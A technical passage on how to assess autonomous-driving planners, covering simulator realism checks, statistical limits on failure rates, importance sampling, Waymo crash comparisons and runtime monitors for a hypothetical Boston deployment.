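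Simulation error can come from the sensor images, the vehicle's motion, the behaviour of other road users or the choice of scenarios. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues mapped, 94% report some validation or measurement, but only 26% (61 studies) use more than one family of measures, such as sensor agreement and safety outcomes. A simulator with convincing images may therefore have no evidence that its passes and failures match those on the road.

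### Sensor images

*Cam2Sim* (Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2026) tested one camera-based steering network on a 450-metre residential street in Munich and in two simulated copies of it. On the road, the car completed all three runs. In the simulation with CARLA's ordinary computer graphics, it failed all three about a fifth of the way along, leaving the road twice and hitting a car once. The researchers then changed only the images, using Gaussian splatting to reconstruct the scene from recorded photographs, and the simulated car completed all three runs.

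Even with the better images, 67% of the simulated positions lay outside the driving corridor, by half a metre on average. The experiment covers one street without moving traffic. Since the network never failed on the road, the experiment also can't show whether the better images would reproduce a real failure.

To measure the effect of rendering, an assessor can give the planner real and rendered images from the same viewpoints and compare its scores S:

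$$\text{gap}=\frac{|S_{real}-S_{sim}|}{\max(S_{real},S_{sim})}$$

*RealEngine* (2025) uses this formula and reports a gap of about 1% for its own simulator. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) reports that a planner scored 62.3 on real images and 61.0 on rendered ones, a gap of 2.1%. The same planner scored 44.2 on images rendered from viewpoints away from the recorded path. Cao and colleagues attribute this drop mainly to the planner, because its recognition of roads and vehicles hardly worsened. That is plausible, but no real photographs from those positions exist to check it against.

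A more basic check is whether a detector recognises the vehicles that a test adds. Theocharous and colleagues report that their inserted vehicles were detectable in over 95% of unobstructed views at 5 to 35 metres. If the Boston planner reads a list of tracked objects, image quality doesn't affect it directly, so the assessor should instead put into that list the position errors and missed detections that the real perception software produces.

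### Vehicle motion

Suppose the simulated brakes respond instantly and the real ones take 0.3 seconds to respond. At 36 km/h the real car travels 3 metres further before stopping, so a simulated stop with 2 metres to spare would be a collision on the road. The standard check is to send identical steering and braking commands to the car and the simulator and compare the resulting speed, position and rotation.

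*Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compared a real car with its simulator in a fast reversing turn. The simulated peak lateral acceleration was 3.5 to 11 times the real one. Speed may account for much of this difference. The simulated car peaked at 12.8 m/s and the real one at 5.6 m/s, which on the same curve would multiply lateral acceleration by about five. Speed does not as easily explain the difference in roll. A car that corners harder should lean more, but the simulated peak roll was only about a tenth of the real one.

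City driving rarely approaches such limits, except in emergencies and on slippery roads. Cao and colleagues simulate the car's motion with a kinematic bicycle model, which treats each axle as a single wheel that never slips. Such a simulator would give the Boston planner the same grip in heavy rain as on a dry road.

### Other road users

Both common traffic models can distort the assessment of a planner. Replayed drivers never give way, so they tend to cause false alarms. IDM drivers tend to cause false confidence because they are too accommodating, according to *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023).

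Waymo's benchmark measures how closely simulated traffic matches recorded traffic. Each entry receives about one second of recorded traffic and simulates the next eight seconds 32 times. The benchmark collects nine quantities for each road user, including speed, acceleration, distance to the nearest object, collisions and leaving the road. It turns the simulated values of each quantity into a histogram and looks up the probability q of the recorded value at each of T time steps:

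$$m=\exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln q(\text{recorded value at }t)\right)$$

The total is a weighted average of the nine values of m, with collisions and road departures counting double.

An exact copy of the recording doesn't score 1, because the histogram ignores the order of speeds in time. Suppose a recorded car drives at 30 km/h half the time and at 50 km/h the other half. An exact copy gives each speed a probability of 0.5, so m is 0.5.

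| Simulated traffic, 2023 | Total | Collisions | Distance to nearest object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed and direction | 0.287 | 0.345 | 0.208 |
| Best entry (MVTE) | 0.645 | 0.893 | 0.383 |
| Copy of the recording | 0.722 | 1.000 | 0.485 |

The best entry came close to the practical maximum overall, but its largest shortfalls included the distance between road users, which matters a great deal for a left turn. Scores from different years may not be comparable. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) gives SUMO, a traffic simulator that uses formulas, a score of 0.653 on the 2024 benchmark. This is higher than the score of the best learned entry of 2023, but it would be surprising if SUMO were really more realistic.

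Entrants to the benchmark simulate the automated vehicle themselves, so a good score doesn't show that the simulated traffic would respond realistically to somebody else's planner. Montali and colleagues also warn that some entries discard simulated futures that contain collisions. If the planner caused those collisions, discarding those futures makes the planner look safer than it is.

Hu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Making the World React Realistically*, put a separate planner in the loop with a *world model*, a learned simulator that generates both the traffic and the camera images. In 288 rare and difficult scenarios from nuPlan recordings, they compared the behaviour of 1,715 other vehicles in simulation with their behaviour in the recordings. They measured the time to collision when a vehicle began to brake or accelerate, how hard it did so, and its relative speed afterwards.

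If p and q are the recorded and simulated shares in each histogram bin, the usual overlap is the sum of the smaller share in every bin. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both histograms with their average m:

$$\text{overlap}=\sum_k\min(p_k,q_k)\qquad JS=\tfrac12\sum_k p_k\ln\frac{p_k}{m_k}+\tfrac12\sum_k q_k\ln\frac{q_k}{m_k}$$

If 60% of recorded drivers brake gently, 30% moderately and 10% hard, and the simulated shares are 30%, 40% and 30%, the overlap is 0.7 and the divergence is 0.055. Identical histograms would have an overlap of 1 and a divergence of 0.

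| Traffic | Mean overlap | Mean divergence | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings | – | – | 3.50% |
| OmniNWM | 0.583 | 0.189 | 23.08% |
| RealEngine | 0.656 | 0.115 | 12.71% |
| World Engine | 0.793 | 0.049 | 10.38% |
| Hu and colleagues' model | 0.920 | 0.007 | 9.74% |

World Engine's simulated drivers began braking at about the right time but braked too hard, with a median peak deceleration of 4.7 m/s² against 2.3 m/s² in the recordings. If a planner turns left too late, an oncoming driver who brakes twice as hard as a real one could prevent the collision, and the planner would pass the test.

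The new model leads in overlap partly because its training rewarded it for matching these same three quantities on other recordings. Its collision rate, a more independent check, is nearly three times the recorded rate of 3.50%, so realistic distributions of braking and speed don't guarantee a realistic number of crashes. The recorded collisions are overlaps between labelled boxes, and some are presumably labelling errors.

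Hu and colleagues also ran the scenarios with and without working brake lights and turn signals on the other vehicles. The lights changed the planner's path by more than 10 centimetres in 24% of scenarios. Hu and colleagues do not report how often this turned a pass into a failure, but a camera-based planner needs a simulator with working lights.

### The mix of scenarios

Even a perfect simulator gives the wrong average failure rate if its scenarios occur in the wrong proportions. Suppose the Boston planner passes 99.5% of ordinary left turns but only 80% of those in which the oncoming driver accelerates. If the oncoming driver accelerates in 1% of the simulated turns but 5% of left turns on the road, the planner will fail 0.7% of the time in simulation and 1.5% on the road.

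The assessor can measure this error by counting each kind of scenario in a random sample of recorded Boston driving and reweighting the test results to match. The sample has to be random because companies tend to save interesting events and delete dull ones. Reweighting can't account for kinds of scenario that the test set lacks.

### One planner in simulation and on the road

The most direct check is to repeat real drives in the simulator. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) did this for one driving policy, using a simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes, with 138 pairs of real and simulated drives at intersections and 75 on curved roads. The correlation between real and simulated results exceeded 0.9 for both the closest distance to another vehicle and the distance from the lane centre. The paper uses this correlation to improve estimates of average road performance from a small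 number of drives.

The result is encouraging, but a high correlation doesn't make the simulated values correct. If a simulator added 2 metres to every true distance, the correlation would still be 1, but some collisions would be recorded as safe passes. The assessor therefore also needs the average difference. Luo and colleagues note that their analysis covers averages and may miss safety-critical cases. In a separate experiment with a four-legged robot, the correlation between simulated and real tracking errors was only 0.07, even though the robot had learned to walk in simulation. Successful training in a simulator is therefore poor evidence that the simulator can predict the machine's errors.

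Neither *Cam2Sim* nor *Sim2Val* compared several planners on the road, so neither shows whether simulation would rank them correctly.

### Cheap and expensive simulators

There is more evidence about rankings when the reference is another simulator. Cao and colleagues' pseudo-simulation, the basis of the NAVSIM v2 benchmark, is a cheap substitute for a closed-loop test. The planner first plans four seconds from a recorded scene and receives a score s₁. It then plans again from several prepared scenes, which show where the car might have ended up. The scores from these scenes count more the closer their starting points xⁱ lie to the car's actual end point x̂:

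$$s=s_1\sum_i \hat w^i s_2^i\qquad \hat w^i\propto\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x^i-\hat x\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

With σ² = 0.1 and positions in metres, scenes starting 0.2 and 0.6 metres away get weights of 0.83 and 0.17. If the planner scores 0.5 in the nearer scene and 1 in the farther one, and s₁ is 0.9, the total is 0.53. A planner that can't recover from its own small errors therefore loses points.

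Across 83 planners, scores from Cao and colleagues' method had a correlation of 0.89 with nuPlan's closed-loop score, compared with 0.83 for the method's first stage alone. The method needs about 13 plans per scenario instead of 80. But many of the planners are variants of one another, and some just continue at a constant rate, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Both tests also use IDM traffic and similar scoring rules, so they share some faults. Cao and colleagues do not claim that their scores correlate with driving on real roads.

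*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published scores from the original, single-stage NAVSIM with scores from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test in CARLA. The rank correlation was 0.90, but with only eight planners, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.5 to 0.98. SafeDrive fell from third place to fifth, and the top two planners swapped places.

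Wang and colleagues attribute SafeDrive's fall in rank to its caution, which they say brings penalties for slow driving. This is doubtful, because the version of Bench2Drive they used reports slow driving separately from the main score, and in their NAVSIM results SafeDrive made more progress than both planners that overtook it in Bench2Drive. The cause is unknown, so an assessor can't predict which other planners NAVSIM would rank wrongly.

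*Mean maximum rank violation*, which *SimFoundry* (2026) uses for robot arms, measures how costly such ranking errors are. For planner i, let I(i) be the planners that the cheap test places on the wrong side of it, and let x be the scores in the more trusted test:

$$\text{MMRV}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j\in I(i)}|x_i-x_j|$$

A planner with no ranking errors contributes zero. For Wang and colleagues' eight planners, the result is 4.8 points on Bench2Drive's 100-point scale, and the worst single error is 9.4 points. A developer could therefore use NAVSIM to screen out a planner that is 30 points worse, but not to choose between two that are five points apart. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), also about robots, adds that the same conditions should cause failures in simulation and in reality. For Boston, this would mean checking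 that rain or an accelerating driver worsens the planner's performance about as much in simulation as on the road.

### What regulators require of a virtual toolchain

Regulators use the term *virtual toolchain* for a simulator together with its models, data and supporting software. The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 on fully automated vehicles and UNECE's guidelines for validating automated driving both call for a credibility assessment of the toolchain. The assessment covers the toolchain's capability, accuracy, correctness of data and algorithms, usability (including the training users need), and fitness for purpose. The table shows the main parts of the assessment, with examples for Boston.

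| Part | Evidence | Boston example |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Software versions, staff skills, origin of the data | The traffic model learned from right-hand traffic |
| Description | Scope, assumptions and known limits | The tyre model does not cover standing water |
| Verification | Tests of code and calculations, sensitivity analysis | Halving the time step barely changes the closest distance |
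| Validation | Comparison with physical tests | Left turns on a test track |
| Uncertainty | Effect of remaining errors on the result | A safety margin added to the pass mark |

Most of this evidence concerns how the manufacturer built and manages the toolchain. A well-documented toolchain can still simulate oncoming drivers who brake twice as hard as real ones, so validation deserves most of the assessor's time, starting with how the manufacturer justifies its accuracy threshold.

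### A minimal check for Boston

The assessor starts with one competence, the left turn across oncoming traffic, and selects 60 scenarios for a test track. In each, a soft dummy car approaches at 30 to 50 km/h and leaves a gap of three to seven seconds. Half the scenarios use a wet surface. Most should lie near the point where the planner switches from waiting to turning, since almost any simulator will get the easy cases right. The developer freezes the simulator's settings before the track tests. Each scenario is then simulated from the positions and speeds measured on the track. The assessor also repeats ten of the scenarios on the track to measure how much results vary from run to run, since that variation isn't simulator error.

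The comparison might look like this.

| | Passed on the track | Failed on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Passed in simulation | 44 | 4 |
| Failed in simulation | 5 | 7 |

The simulator and track verdicts agree in 85% of scenarios, but the simulator missed four of the eleven real failures. With so few failures, the true miss rate could be anywhere from 11% to 69%. More track tests near the switching point would narrow that range.

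To find the cause of the four misses, the assessor can replace one simulated part at a time with track data. If the planner fails in simulation when it receives the object positions recorded on the track, the simulated perception probably had too little error.

The assessor can use errors in the simulated closest distances to set a safety margin. Suppose the simulated distance is on average 0.3 metres too long, with a standard deviation of 0.4 metres. If the errors follow a bell curve, 95% of simulated distances are too long by less than 0.3 + 1.64 × 0.4 ≈ 1 metre. The assessor could then accept a simulated pass only if the planner stays at least a metre farther away than required.

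A track test can't show whether simulated drivers behave like human ones, because the dummy car follows a script. The assessor therefore compares simulated oncoming drivers with recordings of real ones at Boston junctions, checking how often they slow for a turning car and how hard they brake.

The report should then state the conditions under which the simulator may be used, for example left turns in daylight with one oncoming car at 30 to 50 km/h, on wet or dry roads, with the tested software versions. Outside those conditions, a simulated pass is only weak evidence that the planner would pass on the road, though simulated failures are still worth investigating on the track.

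## Estimating how often the planner will fail

Suppose the simulator is accurate enough for left turns and the Boston planner passes all 1,000 that it is tested on. Its failure rate could still be well above zero. A planner that fails on average once in 2,000 turns would get through 1,000 in a row about 61% of the time. The assessor therefore needs an upper limit on the failure rate as well as the observed rate of zero.

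### The limit after a run without failures

If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 increases to 4.7 after one failure, 6.3 after two, 10.5 after five and 17.0 after ten.

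If a planner completes 1,000 simulated cut-ins without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 0.3% per cut-in. A vehicle that meets two cut-ins per 100 km meets 2,000 in 100,000 km, so this limit corresponds to six failures per 100,000 km. To lower the limit to one failure per million kilometres, the planner would have to complete about 60,000 cut-ins without a failure.

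The trials also have to be independent and drawn at random from the cut-ins that occur in traffic, which rules out runs from a failure search. If a developer makes 1,000 variants of 20 recorded cut-ins and the variants of each recording all pass or fail together, the developer has only 20 independent trials, and the limit is 14%.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to road miles, using the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as their benchmark. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles that must be driven without a death, the figure *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* quotes from their report. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take more than twelve years to cover that distance. Other comparisons need hundreds of billions of miles, and Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot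 demonstrate safety in terms of deaths and injuries.

Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles are close to the required 275 million, but they include a fatal crash. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo vehicle, fell into the road and was hit by another car. One fatal crash raises the required distance to 435 million miles. Waymo considers its mileage too small to compare fatal crashes alone.

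### Adding up the scenario categories

A total failure rate combines how often each situation occurs with how often the planner fails in it:

$$\lambda=\sum_{c} e_c\,p_c$$

Here e is the exposure, the number of encounters with category c per kilometre, and p is the probability of failure per encounter. The same weighting applies within a category. *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity* (2024) weights simulated cut-in crashes by how often each combination of gap and closing speed occurs in recorded driving. Without the weights, an evenly spaced grid of tests would count very short gaps, which are rare, far too heavily.

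For Boston, the calculation might look like this, with invented numbers.

| Scenario category | Encounters per 1,000 km | Failures in runs | Failures per million km | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn across oncoming traffic | 200 | 2 in 10,000 | 40 | 126 |
| Blocked lane | 50 | 5 in 10,000 | 25 | 53 |
| Work zone | 5 | 8 in 1,000 | 40 | 72 |
| Cut-in | 20 | 0 in 1,000 | 0 | 60 |
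| Total | | | 105 | 311 |

The total of 311 is cautious because all four rates are unlikely to be at their upper limits at once. Cut-ins account for a fifth of it, although the planner never failed in one. Another 9,000 cut-ins without a failure would reduce their contribution from 60 to 6, so they are an efficient choice for the next simulations.

More simulations do not reduce errors in exposure. If the five work zones per 1,000 km come from a single recording of that length, the 95% interval for their true frequency runs from 1.6 to 11.7. Work zones could then contribute anywhere from 13 to 93 failures per million kilometres, even if the failure probability were known exactly. Exposure also depends on the planner. One that leaves long gaps faces more cut-ins than the human drivers in the recordings did, so the assessor should recount encounters once the vehicle drives itself.

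Missing categories can matter more than either kind of error. In the Boston example, about 0.6% of scenarios were of a type not seen before, and the vehicle met 100 scenarios an hour. At an average speed of 25 km/h, it would meet 24 new-type scenarios per 1,000 km. If the planner failed in one in a hundred of them, this would add 240 failures per million kilometres, more than twice the total of 105 in the table. That total is therefore an estimate for the listed categories only, and the report should give the allowance for unlisted ones on a separate line.

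### Importance sampling

Plain simulation needs a very large number of runs when failures are rare. If the planner fails with probability p, the relative standard error of the estimate after n runs is about 1/√(np). For a failure probability of 1 in 100,000, reducing this error to 5% takes 40 million runs.

*Importance sampling* makes dangerous situations more common in the tests and then corrects for having done so. Let f(x) be the probability of scenario x in normal traffic and g(x) its probability in the tests. Each failure counts with a weight equal to the ratio of the two:

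$$\hat p=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[\text{failure in }x_i]\;\frac{f(x_i)}{g(x_i)}$$

If a scenario is a thousand times as common in the tests as on the road, each failure in it counts as a thousandth of a failure.

In an idealised case, half of the sampled scenarios end in failure and each failure has a weight of 0.00002. The average is then 0.5 × 0.00002, which is the correct failure rate of 1 in 100,000. The relative standard error is 1/√n, so 400 runs give the same 5% error that took 40 million plain runs.

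Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, applied the method to frontal collisions after unsafe cut-ins. They started from recorded human driving and skewed its statistics towards riskier cut-ins. They chose how far to skew them with the cross-entropy method, which runs a batch of tests, shifts the distribution towards the most dangerous ones and repeats. Their tests needed 2,000 to 20,000 times less driving than tests in normal traffic would have. However, the vehicle under test was a mathematical model, and the study covered only one type of crash. A learned planner may fail in scattered situations that a single skewed distribution doesn't cover.

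The main danger of the method is that if g(x) is zero for some failures that do occur in traffic, the estimate leaves them out, and the omission can't be detected from the results. Suppose the Boston planner fails in 1 in 100,000 cut-ins because it brakes late, and in another 1 in 100,000 because the other driver hesitates halfway across. Tests that include only fast cut-ins would miss the second kind of failure and give a rate of 1 in 100,000, which is half the true rate, with a calculated error of only 5%.

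A failure mode that the tests sample very rarely is almost as bad. If hesitating drivers appear in one test in 10,000, 400 runs have a 4% chance of including one. The estimate is half the true rate if none appears, but a single such failure has a weight of 0.1 and raises the estimate to about 26 times what it would otherwise be. Drawing a tenth of the tests from normal traffic limits every weight to 10, which prevents the largest jumps but makes the rare mode no easier to find. The assessor should check that the sampled tests include every failure mode found by the failure search, and report the largest weights along with the estimate.

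Weights also become unstable in long scenarios. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Maneuvers* (2016) alters the lead car's acceleration at every time step, so the weight of a run is a product of many ratios. Shifting the average acceleration by half a standard deviation at each of 50 steps can easily give two ordinary runs weights that differ by a factor of 30. Altering as few steps as possible is therefore a large part of using the method well.

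*Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling* (2024) presents a method meant to find failures and estimate their rate together. It combines rough simulators that need little computation with a detailed one that needs much more. It searches for failures that are likely in traffic and different from those already found, then uses all the simulations to compute an unbiased estimate of the failure rate. "Unbiased" means correct on average for the simulated world, so any error in the detailed simulator carries over to the estimate.

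*TeraSim* (2025) reports a crash rate that comes close to measuring a planner alone. It tested the planning module of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, in a simulator that supplied the true positions of all road users and the state of the traffic lights, so perception errors could not cause crashes. Over about 6,000 test episodes, the module crashed 4.16 times per 1,000 miles, or once every 240 miles. The paper puts this at about 2,000 times the human rate. It also treats the result as validation of the simulator's ability to estimate crash rates, but validation would require comparing the result with Autoware's crash rate on real roads.

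### Combining simulation with road data

Road data are scarce and simulated data may be wrong, so several methods use a little of the first to correct a lot of the second. Luo and colleagues use *control variates*. They repeat n road drives in the simulator and add k further simulated drives. With F for road results and G for simulated ones, the estimate is in essence

$$\hat F=\bar F_n-\beta\,(\bar G_n-\bar G_k)$$

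where the bars are averages and β reflects how closely the two kinds of result move together. Suppose the closest distance to another vehicle averages 3.0 metres on the road, 3.3 metres in simulations of the same drives and 2.9 metres in the additional simulations. The road drives were evidently easier than usual. With β = 0.9, the corrected estimate is 3.0 − 0.9 × 0.4 = 2.64 metres.

With unlimited simulation, the variance falls to 1 − ρ² times its former value, where ρ is the correlation between road and simulation results. At intersections, 138 paired drives gave as narrow an interval for the closest distance as 807 road drives alone would have.

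The method works much less well for crashes. If the simulator reproduces half of the real crashes, and half of its simulated crashes also happened on the road, the correlation ρ is about 0.5 and the variance falls by only a quarter. If the road drives include no crashes, an assessor can't measure the correlation. The method is useful for distances, braking and near misses, but the assessor then needs another argument to relate these to crashes.

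*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) instead tests whether the road failure rate could be much higher than the simulated rate. In its example, there are 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). After the developer improves the simulator, it produces 58 in 2,000 (2.9%), and the comparison passes. By a standard approximation, the road rate could exceed the simulated rate by up to 2.6 percentage points before the improvement and 2.0 points after it. The remaining uncertainty comes almost entirely from the 500 road scenarios, so running more simulations would barely reduce it. An assessor should also ask for new road scenarios at the final check, because a developer who keeps adjusting a simulator to match the same 500 will eventually get a match.

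### Crash rates of driverless fleets

A fleet already in service provides crash rates without a simulator. Only Waymo's has enough published mileage for a useful comparison. The table shows Waymo's own analysis alongside an independent one, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, and both exclude freeways.

| Analysis and outcome | Driverless miles | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
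|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, any injury | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85) |
| Waymo, serious injury or worse | 271.3 million | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99) |
| Teoh and colleagues, police-reportable | 50.0 million | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% (60–75) |
| Teoh and colleagues, injury | 50.0 million | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% (68–89) |

Waymo plots its intervals as error bars. We calculated the intervals in the table from Waymo's counts, treating the human benchmark as exact, so they are somewhat too narrow. The serious-injury figure is based on about three crashes, compared with 58 expected under the benchmark.

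The hard part of these comparisons is counting crashes the same way for both groups, because companies have to report minor contacts that human drivers never mention to the police. Waymo's analysis raises the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes. Teoh and colleagues did not adjust the human figures. Instead, they read the reports on 736 crashes of automated vehicles from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22%. Sixty-four of those crashes involved driverless Waymo vehicles, and the 1.28 in the table is based on these 64.

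The human benchmark varies a great deal with such choices. For San Francisco, Waymo puts it at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo's figure includes the correction for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, while the other covers the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than the benchmark in both analyses, 90% fewer in Waymo's and 76% fewer in that of Teoh and colleagues. An assessor can therefore rely on the direction of the result, but should be wary of quoting any one percentage.

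Insurance claim counts do not depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than for drivers of recent cars with modern assistance systems. The study is less independent than the preprint because Waymo took part in it.

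Crash rates estimated from small subsets of the data can still fall above or below the human rate. Teoh and colleagues found a crash rate in Austin 3% above the human rate, based on two crashes in 0.56 million miles. Their estimate for crashes with cyclists was 19% above the human rate, based on three crashes, with an interval from 62% below to 269% above. Waymo's later, larger count shows 86% fewer injury crashes with cyclists than for human drivers.

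### What the fleet record shows about the planner

All these figures describe a whole service, including perception, maps, remote assistance, the choice of routes and the vehicle itself. They also include crashes that other people caused. Teoh and colleagues counted 64 Waymo crashes. The Waymo vehicle was stopped in 28 of them, and they considered it the main or possibly the main contributor in ten. Ten crashes in 50 million miles give an upper limit of about 0.34 per million miles. If they read the reports correctly, the same limit applies to police-reportable crashes caused mainly by a bad plan, since those would be among the ten.

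Waymo vehicles ran into the back of another car 91% less often than human drivers did. Other cars ran into the back of them only 40% less often, and the interval (65% fewer to 3% more) includes no difference. This reduction may be smaller because the planner brakes when the driver behind doesn't expect it, or because Waymo can do little about drivers who follow too closely. A simulation with the braking removed could distinguish between these explanations, which crash counts can't do.

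Waymo reports 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, where the benchmark predicts 404, but it doesn't separate turns across oncoming traffic from other intersection crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does, but it compares each crash type's share of all crashes, so it doesn't give the rate of left-turn crashes. If left-turn crashes fell by 80% and all other crashes by 90%, left turns would make up a larger share of a much smaller total.

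The record omits planning failures that cause no crash, such as when the taxis drove into a closed construction zone. Injury counts are also lower because 31 of the 64 vehicles were empty, though this can't explain the similar drop in airbag deployments. The comparison group includes drunk and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues state that a lower crash rate than humans does not make a deployment safe. What rate is low enough is a matter for the release decision.

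Waymo's record cannot be used to estimate how often the planner proposed for Boston will fail, because a different developer trained that planner on different data. Its operator could cite Waymo's record as evidence that a low crash rate is achievable on city streets, but would have to show that its own planner achieves one.

### Whether an update resets the count

A common objection is that these miles were driven by software that no longer exists, because every retraining produces a different planner. The objection is formally correct. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on a system-safety mailing list, Jones (2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini, who points out that Kalra and Paddock's argument assumes that the system and the way it is used stay the same.

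Discarding all earlier miles after an update is nevertheless too strict. Suppose the assessor is 95% confident that the old version's failure rate is below some limit and 90% confident that the new version is no worse. The new version is then below the same limit with at least 85% confidence. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* points to existing models for this kind of reasoning, which could draw on both simulated and road data. But after five such updates without new evidence, the guaranteed confidence falls to 45%. The old miles therefore keep some of their value only if there is strong evidence that each update did not make the planner worse, or if new miles replace them quickly.

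Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions because, it says, splitting them would leave too few for each. The published totals allow a rough comparison of newer and older software in Phoenix. The article on Waymo's Phoenix data gives 0.58 injury crashes per million miles up to December 2025, and Waymo gives 0.56 up to June 2026. Subtracting the earlier totals from the later ones leaves about 12 crashes in the latest 23.5 million miles, or 0.5 per million, with an interval from 0.26 to 0.89. The newer software was apparently no worse than the old, although the data would also fit a 50% increase in the crash rate.

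Large fleets can quickly gather new evidence after an update. According to Waymo (2026), its analysis covered just over 220 million miles at the end of March, about 50 million more than three months earlier. At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, the fleet would have about seven in 10 million miles on average. If an update doubled the rate, an alarm set at 12 crashes would have about a 69% chance of detecting the change within that distance, with a 4% chance of a false alarm. Waymo drives 10 million miles in less than three weeks. A Boston fleet of 50 cars, each covering 100 miles a day, would need five and a half years, so its operator would have to rely mainly on evidence gathered before each update goes on the road.

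## Detecting situations outside the planner's competence while driving

A failure rate estimated before release is an average, and the vehicle will still encounter scenes where the planner does much worse. A *runtime monitor* is on-board software that uses the current scene to assess whether the vehicle can rely on the planner's latest plan. If not, the vehicle switches to a *fallback*, such as a simpler planner, slower driving or a stop.

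### How early the alarm has to come

At 30 mph (13.4 m/s), the highest speed limit in the example ODD, stopping gently at 2 m/s² takes 6.7 seconds and 45 metres. An emergency stop at 8 m/s² takes 1.7 seconds and 11 metres. A two-second warning therefore leaves time for an emergency stop but not for a gentle one.

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) counts a failure as caught only if the alarm comes no later than the failure. For a car, the deadline should be earlier, at the last moment when the fallback could still prevent the crash. An assessor can find that moment by rerunning a failed simulation and starting the fallback later each time.

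It may be hard to get any warning before a planner fails. *BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) recorded people driving with assistance systems and tried to predict, up to five seconds ahead, when they would take back control. Without the driver's steering and pedal inputs, all the models scored close to the base rate. Drivers take over for many reasons besides a bad plan, so this result doesn't measure how well a planner can be monitored. But it is a reason to ask for evidence that a usable signal exists several seconds before a failure.

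### Rule checks, uncertainty and novelty

| Monitor | What it reads | Extra computation | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule check | The plan, the map and tracked road users | Small | Objects that perception missed |
| Ensemble | Plans from several networks | One run per network, less if they share layers | Errors that all the networks make |
| Out-of-distribution detector | The scene, or the network's internal features | Small to moderate | Failures in familiar-looking scenes |
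| Learned failure predictor | Scene, features or plan, plus past failures | Small to moderate | Failures unlike the past ones |

Rule checks are the easiest to inspect. *DriveSafer* (2026) checks whether a learned planner's path stays on the drivable part of the map and generates alternatives if it doesn't. The number of plans with a score of zero fell from 653 to 340 in 12,146 test scenes. The check accounts for only part of the drop, because the planner's training also included new penalties for unsafe plans. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) predicts the states a command would lead to and substitutes slow lane following if any of them is unsafe. It has so far monitored only a rule-based planner.

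An *ensemble* consists of several networks trained for the same task, and their disagreement serves as a measure of uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) saves computation by giving several outputs a common encoder, the part of the network that first processes the input. But if the encoder discards the information about a cyclist, all the outputs miss the cyclist and may still agree perfectly.

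A single planner can also provide an uncertainty estimate if it scores many candidate paths. Sima, Chitta and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur*, sorted 100 candidates into five directions, from sharp left to sharp right, and converted the total score of each direction into a share p. Their measure is the entropy of the shares:

$$H=-\sum_{a=1}^{5}p_a\ln p_a$$

If "forward" gets 90% of the score and "slight left" gets 10%, H is 0.33. If three directions get 50%, 30% and 20%, H is 1.03, above the alarm threshold of 0.8.

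In a test where 15.6% of the frames were failures, the measure caught 62.8% of the failures and had an overall accuracy of 73.6%. These figures imply that it also flagged 24% of the good frames, so only about a third of its alarms were true. A monitor that never raised an alarm would have scored 84.4%, so an assessor should ignore accuracy when failures are rare.

The result is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Sima and colleagues define a failure as a score of zero, but the planner averages 90.3 out of 100 on the same test set, which is impossible if 15.6% of frames score zero. The planner's collision and road-departure scores imply that fewer than 4% do. If 4% of frames were failures and the monitor's detection rates stayed the same, only one alarm in ten would be correct.

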